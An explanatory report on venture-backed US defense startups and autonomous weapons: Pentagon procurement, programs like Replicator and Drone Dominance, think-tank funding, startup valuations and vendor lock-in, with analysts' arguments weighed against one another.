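# What defense analysts say about venture-backed weapons startups and autonomous systems

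## Who are these analysts, and what are they arguing about?

Defense startups are young companies that develop weapons or military software largely with venture capital (money from investors who buy stakes in risky new firms) and then try to sell the product to the government. Well-known American examples are Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and the software that links them; Shield AI, whose software flies aircraft without a pilot; and Saronic, which builds crewless boats. Their founders and investors say they can arm the US military faster and more cheaply than the established contractors. Analysts at several Washington research institutes who have examined this claim disagree about it, partly because it combines questions of bureaucracy, finance and engineering.

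The established contractors, called primes, are large companies that hold major weapons contracts directly with the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War). Five of them dominate. Hartung and Semler, in *Profits of War*, put their Pentagon contracts from 2020 through 2024 at $771 billion. Lockheed Martin received $313 billion of that, and RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman received the rest. The concentration dates from the end of the Cold War. According to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, told about two dozen executives at a dinner in 1993 to plan for lasting cuts, and within a couple of decades mergers had reduced the industry from dozens of firms to these five. The newcomers are still much smaller. The Bulletin counted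 about $5.8 billion earmarked for the military work of nine AI companies in the last fiscal year, out of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

### Two ways to pay for a weapon

A traditional weapons purchase begins with a requirement, a document in which the military sets out what a new weapon must do. The service that wants the weapon finds money for it in the budget, holds a competition and pays the winner to develop it, often by reimbursing its costs and adding a fee. After testing, the service orders the weapon in quantity. A weapon or system with its own line in the Pentagon's multiyear budget plan is called a program of record. Suppliers prize that status because it brings money year after year. Palantir, a data-analysis company founded in 2003, recently gained it for Maven, software that helps commanders follow a battle and recognize targets.

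Startups reverse the usual order by developing a product before the Pentagon asks for it. In *Where Do We Go from Here?* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, Susanna Blume, formerly the Pentagon's director of cost assessment, writes that investors and startups bet they can work out what the department would buy if it existed, and pay for the development themselves. The company then offers the finished product at a price. The military gets something it never had to specify if the bet succeeds, and investors, not taxpayers, lose their money if it fails. A company that paid for its own development also generally keeps stronger rights over the design and code, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to give the work to another company later.

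In practice the two models overlap. Startups accept government development money, and Blume notes that the older companies have begun to use venture funding and form partnerships with newcomers. Blume also argues that the established industry still makes most of the military's equipment and largely delivers what the department asks for, so part of the fault for the old system's problems lies with the department, which does not know what it wants or cannot convey it.

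Many new suppliers fail in the "valley of death," the gap between a funded prototype and a production contract. The Pentagon is the only American customer for most weapons and plans its budgets years ahead, so a startup with a successful prototype may have to pay its engineers for a long time before any large order arrives. Critics often blamed the delay on the Pentagon's joint process for approving requirements, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since abolished.

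The law defines a nontraditional contractor as a firm that has done no Pentagon work under the government's full cost-accounting rules for at least a year. Congress created the category to attract companies that find those rules too burdensome, but it includes many businesses that are neither young nor venture-funded. Statistics can therefore show a rise in awards to nontraditional contractors even when awards to startups haven't risen.

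### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A crewless boat that steers itself across an ocean is autonomous in the everyday sense, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses what it attacks. A shipboard gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself meets the definition, even with a sailor standing by to stop it. Navies have used such guns for decades.

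The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon issued the policy in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update, which suggests the existing wording still stood that summer. The article starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

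### Three disputes that come apart

The analysts disagree about three things. The first is whether startups can fix the Pentagon's buying problems or are just held back by them. The second is what the military risks by relying on suppliers that depend on money from investors, who put about $49 billion into defense technology in 2025 by one estimate. The third is how reliable autonomous systems are, and whether the Pentagon is fielding them before anyone knows.

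Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A company might deliver a drone in one year where a prime contractor would need ten, then go bankrupt and leave the military with aircraft that nobody can repair. A profitable company with a full order book might sell software that mistakes a tractor for a tank. Evidence that contracts now take months instead of years is relevant to the dispute over buying, but it doesn't show whether the software identifies targets correctly.

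Both sides can cite the case of Rebellion Defense, a military software startup. This account comes from *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint. Two years after its founding, the company had $150 million in venture capital and a valuation of $1 billion. Its future depended on selling the Pentagon an AI tool for detecting battlefield threats, but it failed to win the funding in 2023 and lost its chief executive. Investors bore the loss, as advocates of the startup model promise, and the public did not pay for a cost overrun. But the company had proved a fragile supplier, and if a larger one with weapons already in service had been in the same position, the government would have faced pressure to bail it out. The company's finances don't show whether the tool worked.

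The disputes can still affect one another. The Quincy Institute argues that the influx of private money could push AI-controlled weapons into service before anyone has properly tested them. Showing that the money has this effect would require evidence from testing as well as from finance.

### The institutions and Paul Scharre

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a bipartisan think tank that former officials founded in 2007. Its work includes defense, technology and relations with Asia. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its reports represent only their authors' views. The larger Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) began at Georgetown University in 1962, became independent in 1987, and has more than 275 full-time staff by its own count. General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became its chief executive in 2026.

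Another Georgetown policy institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. It first focused on artificial intelligence and had more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021, according to the *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

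War on the Rocks is a publication with no single view on startups or autonomy. Its founder, Ryan Evans, also founded a software company whose customers include the armed services, according to its page *Ryan Evans*. Outside authors pitch their own arguments to the editors, and the site's *Writer portal* now directs pitches on defense technology, industry and finance to a separate desk called Cogs of War. The publication can run articles for and against the same policy, so each argument, and any conflict of interest, belongs to the individual writer.

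Paul Scharre's work comes up throughout this debate. Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked on policy for autonomous systems in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09. He is now at CNAS. His book *Army of None* (2018) covers how autonomous weapons work and what limits people might place on them. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) covers the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, which Scharre divides into data, computing power, talent and institutions.

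### Who pays the analysts

CNAS and CSIS both accept money from weapons makers, and both publish their donors' names. In *Our Donors*, CSIS lists everyone who gives $5,000 or more. *Corporations*, CSIS's undated list of corporate donors, puts General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX in the top band, $250,000 and up, and Boeing one band below. It also includes two venture-funded firms that sell to the military. Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, is in Boeing's band, and Epirus, which makes microwave weapons against drones, is in the lowest, below $50,000. Anduril, Shield AI, Saronic and Palantir are not on the list.

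CNAS sells corporate partnerships in tiers. According to its price list, a company that pays $35,000 can request two private briefings a year with CNAS experts. A company that pays $125,000 or more can request six and can also nominate an executive for the center's board of advisors.

The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker is the most complete count of this money. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the institute's brief that launched the tracker, found that large defense companies gave at least $34.7 million to 50 American think tanks from 2019 through 2023. The Atlantic Council received the most, $10.2 million, followed by CNAS with $6.6 million and CSIS with $4.1 million. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that CNAS received $1.42 million in 2024 alone. By March 2026, the tracker's running totals were $8.1 million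 for CNAS and $6.2 million for CSIS.

These sums are minimums, because most think tanks report donations in ranges and the tracker adds up the lower ends. They also leave out most young firms, because the Think Tank Funding Tracker's *About* page limits the count to the 100 largest defense companies by revenue and nine additions, including Palantir. Of the companies counted, Northrop Grumman, a prime contractor, gave the most in 2024, with $1.1 million by the Quincy Institute's figures. Startups also give to defense research. The *Our Supporters* page of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, lists Anduril and Shield AI as donors, and the Ronald Reagan Institute's *Our Supporters* page lists Palantir as a major partner.

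Critics infer that the money shapes the analysis. Ben Freeman, who directs the Quincy Institute program behind the tracker, argues that a think tank is less likely to criticize a contractor if doing so would endanger its donations. *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* in Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, cites CSIS, which has promoted the Golden Dome missile shield while taking at least $250,000 each from five companies eligible to work on it. The article also gives a more direct example from 2016, when CNAS received $250,000 for a report on drone exports, a subject in which the United Arab Emirates had a strong interest. CNAS's chief executive at the time sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal with the words "Please let us know whether this is what you had in mind."

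The institutions reply that donors do not control what they publish. CNAS says it accepts each contribution on the written condition that it keeps full control of the content. CSIS says in *Ethics & Accountability* that its scholars are independent, that it does not lobby and that it enforces strict conflict-of-interest rules. In *Financial Information*, it says it discloses project funding on the relevant publication. The Quincy Institute gives both centers four stars out of five for transparency, the same score it gives itself.

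Those policies address the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but they do less to prevent self-censorship, which the political scientists Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas found in interviews with staff at think tanks that work on nuclear weapons. Analysts who hope to have a grant renewed can censor themselves without being told to. On the other hand, the Emirati case involved a foreign government and a commissioned report, and the Quincy Institute calls such cases rare. It also concedes that its data do not imply causation, since donors may seek out people who already agree with them.

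If corporate money does tilt the work of CNAS and CSIS, the visible donations suggest that it favors the primes, or higher military spending in general, more than startups. The CNAS series on the defense industry, which Blume's essay concludes, is harder to judge because CNAS acknowledges corporate support without naming the companies in that acknowledgment, and it invited people from both new and established firms to write. Blume advises startups to be realistic about how hard the defense business is and warns older companies that they will suffer if they don't adapt.

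Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, started CSET with $55 million over five years. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Further grants brought the center's available funding above $100 million by 2021. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, is also the largest foundation donor to CNAS in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a summary of tax filings, with about $3.5 million in 2023 and 2024. If arms makers' money softens criticism of weapons, this money could similarly favor warnings about AI.

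## Can startups fix the way the Pentagon buys weapons?

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre counts institutions among the four areas of competition in AI, because a military gains little from a technology until it buys it, learns to use it and changes how it fights. Scharre argues that slow adoption limits the US military more than any lack of inventions. *Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs in June after the war with Iran, takes this further. It argues that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months and anyone can get cheap drones, so the advantage goes to the military that adopts them first. Britain, for example, pioneered aircraft carriers but then gave naval aviation to the Royal Air Force instead of the navy and fell behind Japan and the United States.

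In the essay, Scharre blames culture and bureaucracy for much of the American delay. The services defend old habits, as the US Navy did when it resisted the change from sail to steam, and the Pentagon sets requirements, budgets and buys too slowly for AI. But Scharre also says the country is bad at building anything cheaply or expanding production quickly. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. A startup could plausibly help with production, but it is harder to see how it could reform the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy.

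Scharre thinks the United States, with 140 times Ukraine's GDP, should be able to come close to Ukraine's output. That looks optimistic given the cost differences described in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Ukrainian factories use cheap Chinese parts, which American rules restrict in US weapons, and pay their workers about a tenth as much as American factories do.

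### How much do startups sell?

Three counts of newcomers seem to contradict one another, but they use different categories. In December 2025, Jeans, Stone and Brock of Reuters used data from the analytics firm Govini to show that startups had doubled their share of contracts. CSIS's July 2026 progress report, *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, describes thousands of new firms entering the market. Bresler, Bresler and Lipa (2026), in *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?*, conclude that the market remains largely closed to outsiders.

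| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans and colleagues | Startups' share of Pentagon contracts to defense firms | First three quarters of 2025 | 1.3%, up from 0.6% a year earlier |
| CSIS | Firms new to the defense market | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | About 5,000 each year |
| CSIS | Contract dollars to nontraditional contractors | Fiscal 2025 | $122.6 billion, up from $60.9 billion in fiscal 2015 |
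| Bresler and colleagues | Companies entering and leaving as direct contractors | Fiscal 2015 to 2024 | 59,189 entered and 94,849 left |

Only the Govini figure measures startups, and it appears to leave out every supplier other than primes, European firms and startups, since the shares Reuters gives for those three groups (92%, 6.6% and 1.3%) add up to 99.9%. Over the year, startups gained 0.7 percentage points and European firms lost 0.8, while the primes' share held steady, so the figures don't show startups taking business from the primes.

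The $122.6 billion includes more than startup revenue, since even a wholesaler that sells the military ordinary fuel can count as nontraditional. Total contract spending also grew over the decade, from $275 billion in fiscal 2015 to $462 billion in fiscal 2024 by Bresler and colleagues' count. Combining the two sources suggests that nontraditional firms' share of spending rose from about 22% to about 27%, though this estimate is rough because the sources' years and definitions don't quite match.

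The two counts of new firms are similar. The 59,189 entrants average about 5,900 a year, slightly more than the 5,000 that CSIS presents as a recovery after several years of decline. Both sources use the government's contract database, but Bresler and colleagues also count departures. They say two companies leave for every one that arrives, although their own totals give a ratio of 1.6. More than 43% of the entrants were gone after one year. Some of that turnover is harmless, since about 15% of the single-year vendors were hotels where the military booked rooms.

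The study's harshest finding is that 83% of the entrants were "traditional" suppliers rather than innovative ones. This depends on a scoring system that gives three points for an award from the Pentagon's small-business research programs, two for a prototype agreement, two for research work, and one each for several other signals, such as selling a commercial product. A company with two points or fewer counts as traditional. A startup that builds a drone with its investors' money and sells it on an ordinary contract could earn just two points, one for being small and one for a commercial product, and so count as traditional. The score can therefore miss the business model that startups advertise. The study also leaves out subcontracts, and its authors work for a company that sells data analysis to federal clients. The study is good evidence that newcomers in general don't stay long, but it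 can't show how venture-backed weapons makers have done.

### The second valley of death

A startup that wins a production order may still not become a lasting supplier. Brian Katz calls the next obstacle the "second valley of death" in *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay in the CNAS series on the defense industry. Katz works for Vannevar, a venture-backed defense technology company of the kind his proposals would help.

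In Katz's account, the first valley, between prototype and production, has narrowed. A company can now sell a military command tens of millions of dollars' worth of working systems a year. To grow further, it needs a program of record worth $100 million or more. The command that liked the system rarely controls that money, and the program offices that do control it have more reason to continue their existing projects than to take on a disruptive newcomer.

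Even a willing office usually has to pay for a new system by cutting spending on an old one, which contractors and members of Congress will defend. As the decision moves up through service headquarters to Congress, more people can block the new system and fewer are responsible for what happens in the field. At every stage, it is easier to keep funding what is already in the budget.

Katz gives no example of a company stuck at this point, and the essay loosely restates the Govini figure as a share of all Pentagon contract spending in 2025. But people without the same commercial interest describe a similar mechanism. Steckler reports that the Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional appropriators have repeatedly blocked the change. In *Move Fast and Scale*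 (2026), Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary until January 2025, and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman recall that any of the many offices along the way could stop a program, while none could approve it alone. They add that the valleys are useful when they weed out weaker ideas, a benefit Katz doesn't mention.

Katz's remedies all require government action. The services would name someone responsible for each system once it reached production. Congress would provide temporary funding, with a deadline for deciding whether to expand, defer or end the purchase. Success in the field would trigger a budget review.

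In a summary of the series, Blume is more cautious about what better budgeting can achieve, and expects security rules, compliance costs and funding delays to remain even if the government makes doing business easier. The Pentagon has begun signing long-term framework agreements that show companies what it intends to buy, but Blume warns that stretched supply chains limit how far industry can respond.

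Founders and investors often blame regulation for the Pentagon's problems buying weapons, and some trace them to its 1993 dinner for executives. In the Foreign Affairs essay *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*, Mullins (2026) replies that the industry was already shrinking by then and that Washington later tried the remedy startups now propose. Laws passed in 1994 and 1996 cut military-specific rules and made commercial technology the default choice. But from 1989 to 1999, the government's defense acquisition workforce shrank by half, so fewer people had to manage more complicated contracts. Mullins wants the Pentagon to hire more buyers and engineers who can tell whether a product matches the company's pitch, and to invest in public shipyards and arsenals.

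The history doesn't fully support Mullins's argument. Washington loosened the rules and cut staff at the same time, so the loss of staff may have caused most of the harm. Lighter rules might work for a buyer with enough experts. Mullins has a stronger case against the idea that startups will restore competition by themselves. By Mullins's count, Anduril had bought nine companies since 2017 and Shield AI three since 2021. In DefenseScoop's *Data highlights US defense industry's modern separation from the broader economy*, Greg Allen of CSIS welcomes the return of venture capital but notes that it is funding a new generation of defense specialists, when the military would gain more from companies that also succeed in commercial markets.

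### Replicator: thousands promised, hundreds confirmed

Replicator was the Pentagon's best-known attempt to get past these obstacles. Hicks announced it in August 2023. It aimed to deter China by fielding "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. Scharre called the agenda bold in his testimony to a House subcommittee that October, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023).

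Replicator started without its own budget line. Its leaders planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, initially by drawing on existing budgets and moving money between accounts with Congress's approval. The services bought the systems, and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, worked to remove delays. Officials also ran approvals in parallel. They could confirm a requirement on one secure call with everyone involved, instead of sending a memo from a combatant command to the Joint Staff and then to a service.

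Scharre concluded in 2026 that Replicator had yielded only hundreds of systems. In an account published the same month, Hicks and Sherman say the program was on track when they left office in January 2025, and they rely on public statements for later events. A former Defense Innovation Unit official said at a Brookings Institution panel, *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that by June 2025 the military had received hundreds of systems and had thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry met the August deadline and, if it did not, "cannot say why."

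This doesn't rebut Scharre's number, and Steckler also puts the total at the deadline in the hundreds. Deliveries may have reached the thousands later, and much of the program is secret, but no public figure shows that they did. Hicks and Sherman make a better case that Replicator prepared the way for larger purchases. They estimate that a July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion toward more weapons of the same kinds. The war in Ukraine was also pushing Congress in that direction, so it is hard to say how much credit Replicator deserves. Two of the other analysts were also involved in Replicator. Hicks and Sherman name Mullins as an early team member and Blume as an official the team consulted.

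The accounts of what went wrong focus mostly on the government. Hicks and Sherman point to Congress, which passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for fiscal 2025. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the services had insisted on using existing contracts and that a committee of the military branches had chosen the aircraft. Most of the systems delivered were Switchblades, drones that dive into their targets and cost roughly $100,000 each. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition.

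Replicator's entire $1 billion would have bought only about 10,000 Switchblades. AeroVironment, which makes them, is a publicly traded company founded in 1971, so the program is a poor test of startups. Newer suppliers did take part, however. By November 2024, more than 30 hardware and software companies had won awards, three-quarters of them nontraditional contractors.

A much smaller company moved faster outside Replicator. SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the military was using it in combat less than a year later. Steckler notes the firm may have had as few as 15 employees and had no known venture funding. The case suggests a simple design and a contract ready to sign can matter more than investors' money, although nobody yet knows how many drones SpektreWorks can make.

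### Which barriers can a company remove?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

Startups can help most with the technical problems. Object-recognition software running on a drone's small onboard computer performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions, and private engineers are well placed to narrow that gap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian startup, already sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone.

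Industrial capacity depends on both startups and the Pentagon. The missile startup Castelion is building a factory with its own money, but CSIS links that expansion to the Pentagon's plan to buy some 12,000 of its missiles over five years. Startups also can't quickly replace the Chinese batteries and motors that most small drones depend on. Blue Water Autonomy, which builds crewless ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete for engines with builders of AI data centers, who buy the same models for their generators.

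Companies can do little about culture, bureaucracy and politics. Steckler illustrates the problem of culture with the Army's pairing of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones, which began in 2014. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. A startup could have offered a better drone, but it couldn't have changed a promotion system that rewarded officers for persisting and reporting success.

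The Pentagon has started to reform its bureaucracy by giving single executives control over whole groups of related weapons, which resembles Katz's proposal for clear ownership. Steckler doubts this is enough. A joint office has managed the F-35 fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, yet the program has had more than a decade of delays and its cost has grown by $250 billion. The Pentagon has also lost about 8% of its civilian workforce, including people needed to carry out the reforms.

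The last three barriers arise when a product is nearly ready or finished. Companies can run their own trials and make drones easier to fly, but the military decides what counts as an adequate test, trains the operators, keeps drones and crewed aircraft from colliding and writes the rules for using force.

That division of labor helps in judging startups' claims about speed. Gary Steele, Shield AI's chief executive, expects the company's autonomous fighter to go from conception to first flight in less than two years, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’*. The same Fortune article cites a July finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that major weapons programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Steele's covers only the time to first flight, before the company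 has to produce the aircraft in quantity and the military has to learn to use it.

### Drone Dominance and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Drone Dominance Program, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, tests whether large orders can create an American small-drone industry. CSIS describes a $1.1 billion effort to field about 300,000 drones by the end of 2027, while Scharre puts the target at 340,000. At the lower number, the budget averages about $3,700 per drone, a small fraction of the Switchblade's price.

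Steckler reports that SkyFall, a Ukrainian producer working with a British partner, won the first phase with a score of 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judging criteria included ease of use and speed of production. A human pilot controls SkyFall's drone through a fiber-optic cable that trails behind it, so its win reflects manufacturing and wartime experience more than autonomy.

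Larger weapons offer startups another way across Katz's second valley. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles from Anduril and three other manufacturers between 2027 and 2029. Katz says startups lack this kind of multiyear commitment. But CSIS cautions that cheaper replacements for the munitions used against Iran are not yet in production, and that the Pentagon has not yet shown that its reforms can reliably move prototypes into large-scale production.

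On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems across the military, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) presents it as an answer to a buying system that can't keep pace with technology. The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 as the military's twelfth combatant command but needs Congress's approval, according to Weeks's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026), on the antiwar news site Antiwar.com.

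The command could give autonomous systems the single owner that Katz says they need, but much depends on whether it gets its own purchasing budget. Most combatant commands direct operations and leave major purchases to the services. Special Operations Command, where a new group took over Replicator in 2025, is an exception because it has its own buying authority. Without similar authority, the new command could test and recommend a startup's drone but would have to persuade the Army, Navy or Air Force to pay for it. Even with that authority, it would still compete with the services' existing programs for money from Congress.

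## What are the risks of depending on venture-funded suppliers?

Investors value defense startups very highly. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* that Anduril was worth $61 billion by July 2026, Shield AI $12.7 billion and Saronic $9.25 billion. Venture funds put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the same quarter of 2024. Early-stage companies were raising money at 17 to 50 times their annual revenue, and sometimes more.

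Supporters see venture funding as a bargain for the military. *Venture Capital and National Security*, by Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray (Hoover Institution, November 2026), describes the startups as a privately financed reserve of companies. But the military comes to rely on companies that themselves rely on investors. Such a supplier can run out of money, survive without growing large enough to matter, become too expensive to replace, or fail to get the parts it needs. Prime contractors face versions of the same risks.

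### How much would Anduril have to sell?

A comparison with the primes shows roughly how much growth these prices assume. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) cites figures showing that Palantir's market value, more than $400 billion in August 2026, exceeded that of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics combined. By Hartung and Semler's count, Lockheed Martin alone received an average of $62.6 billion a year in Pentagon contracts from 2020 through 2024. If the three primes are valued at $400 billion together and only Lockheed's Pentagon contracts are counted as revenue, their value is about 6.4 times their revenue. This calculation favors the startups because it leaves out everything the other two companies earn, which makes the primes' multiple look higher than it is.

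At 6.4 times revenue, Anduril would need sales of about $9.5 billion a year to be worth $61 billion. If the primes' true multiple were 2, it would need $30.5 billion. The 100 leading startups tracked by the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry organization, together won $4.3 billion in awards in 2025. A young company priced at 50 times revenue would have to increase its sales almost eightfold just to keep its value at the generous multiple of 6.4. Investors don't expect these sales immediately, and foreign and commercial customers could account for some of them, but most of the growth would have to come from the Pentagon.

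Anduril's own leaders think valuations have risen faster than the business. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, told a conference in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble" and that cheap capital raises expectations of what a company can deliver. Weeks earlier, *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) had put the company's value at $31 billion, about half the July figure. Trae Stephens, an Anduril cofounder who is also a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, blames competition among funds, which win deals by offering higher prices. He warns that a startup could be spending millions of dollars a month without a production contract when investors lose patience. Anduril competes with other startups for capital, so its leaders may benefit from making investors choosier, but they would also lose money if the whole sector fell.

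In *The Defense-Tech Bubble is Headed for Consolidation*, the investor Jordan Blashek (2026) expects the bubble to burst within 18 months because startups can compete for much less of the defense budget than their sales pitches imply. Of the $1.5 trillion the administration requested for 2027, only about $760 billion would buy or develop equipment. Of that, $280 billion depended on a bill Congress had not passed, and most of the remaining $480 billion was already committed to existing programs.

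Earlier predictions of a collapse were wrong. In late 2021 Katherine Boyle, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the Pentagon had "at most, two years" before private capital dried up. Gevalt (2022), also a venture investor, disagreed in *Fear Not the Demise of Venture Capital Funding for Defense*. Anduril was then worth $4.6 billion, and investment has since grown enormously. The failed predictions are a reason to doubt any predicted date for a crash, but they don't reduce the required sales.

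### Does venture funding encourage hype?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (2026) that venture-funded weapons startups are "compelled to overpromise." Schwarz explains that investors typically want to see progress within 18 to 24 months, in time for the next funding round. Military buying is slow and subject to oversight, so a startup may have few sales to show by then and has to persuade investors with promises about the future instead.

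Schwarz's evidence is mostly about language. In a promotional video, Palantir declares that "battles are won before they begin." Britain wants an army that is "10x more lethal," a phrase Schwarz traces to startup investors, who look for products ten times better than the competition. These examples show that the vocabulary of venture capital has reached the armed forces, but not that a company misled a military buyer about what its weapon could do. Schwarz also doesn't compare startups' claims with those of established contractors, which have their own reasons to overpromise when they compete for a program, as the F-35's cost growth suggests.

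Stephens's remark that investors currently don't mind a lack of production contracts supports part of the argument. If that is right, a good story can take the place of sales. Blashek cites a Reuters report that four former staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation for a military cyber company that had no product. The deal is better evidence that investors are optimistic than that generals have been deceived. A better test of Schwarz's claim would compare what startups and primes promised about their weapons with how the weapons performed in trials.

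### Which startups are likely to fail?

In an October 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, FitzGerald divides defense technology into two markets. Companies in the first have production contracts and recurring revenue, and new capital is concentrating there. Companies in the second depend on prototypes, pilot projects and discretionary funds, and many are running out of time. Record investment and widespread failure can therefore happen together, which FitzGerald thinks people miss when they ask whether "the" market will collapse.

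CNAS's profile *Ben FitzGerald* lists FitzGerald as a partner at Lupa, a private investment firm, who previously worked on acquisition at the Pentagon and was an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Rebellion Defense's archived profile, also titled *Ben FitzGerald*, lists FitzGerald as the startup's chief executive and an early investor. Rebellion's threat-detection tool failed to win Pentagon funding in 2023. FitzGerald therefore has direct experience of the second market and a financial interest in how investors see it.

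Government auditors examined 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit made from 2016 to 2023. They found that 14% led to production, but the rate was 51% among prototypes that companies had completed. Some successes may be missing because the Pentagon doesn't track how often a prototype leads to a standard contract. A startup that finishes its prototype seems to have roughly even odds of reaching production, which is still risky for a company with one product.

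Most failures in the second market would cost the military a prototype or a small purchase. FitzGerald expects them to attract little attention, because funds don't advertise their losses and little public money is involved. Bankruptcy would do more harm after a large order, since units could be left with drones that nobody updates or repairs. Another company might buy the startup and continue supporting its product, and Blashek and FitzGerald expect many mergers and acquisitions. The primes are less likely to run out of money, but the government would find it much harder to let one close. The five largest received 30% of Pentagon contract spending in 2024.

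A startup can also disappoint the military without going bankrupt. In the CNAS essay on the second valley of death, Katz warns of "zombie primes," companies too big to fail or be acquired but too small to change the market. They would survive on contract renewals, without the long-term orders that justify building factories and hiring workers. If enough startups end up this way, Katz expects investors' returns to fall toward those of traditional defense companies and venture capital to leave. The established primes already have the large programs that these startups lack, but one of the main complaints against them is that they produce missiles and ships too slowly.

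### Cheap drones and expensive software

The essay Panter (2025), in *A Skeptic’s View of the Hype Machine and Business Model*, gives a different reason for concern, one that applies even if the startups thrive. Jonathan Panter, a former Navy officer at the Council on Foreign Relations, reasons about how a company that sells cheap weapons can make money:

1. Cheap hardware earns a lot only if customers keep using it up and replacing it. In peacetime, sales slow once the military has equipped its units and filled its warehouses.
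2. Exports can't make up the difference. Primes keep production lines open by selling abroad, but allies can build simple drones for themselves.
3. Large numbers of cheap drones and missiles are useful only if they work together, and operators can't control each one by hand. They need software such as Anduril's Lattice or Shield AI's Hivemind.
4. The military can't manage dozens of these systems at once, so it will settle on one or a few.
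5. A company could therefore sell its hardware at little or no profit, then earn its money from licenses and updates once the military can't do without the software.

The result would be vendor lock-in, a dependence on one supplier that makes switching slow or expensive. Panter also doubts that the startup boom will produce hundreds of competitors and predicts "six or seven primes" instead of five.

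The first step of the argument looks weaker now than it did in August 2025. The Pentagon has since planned to buy about 300,000 small drones and 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, so hardware alone could support some companies for several years, though those plans depend on future budgets. In a podcast with War on the Rocks' founder, the investor Sherman Williams raised the danger of relying on defense spending that may not last (Evans and Williams, 2025, *What it Takes for Dual-Use Tech Companies to Truly Succeed*). Panter also presents the software strategy only as a possibility ("perhaps the true business model") and gives no contract terms or revenue figures to show that a company is following it.

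Open-interface rules are only a partial remedy. The Pentagon's "modular open systems approach" calls for equipment built from parts with standard connections, so that the military can swap one company's component for another's. Panter accepts that Lattice, Hivemind and their rivals should in theory be able to work together under these rules, but thinks connecting many of them would be inefficient for the military and unprofitable for the companies. Standard connections might let a Shield AI program send commands to an Anduril drone, but they wouldn't give the government the right to modify Anduril's code or spare it the cost of retraining operators.

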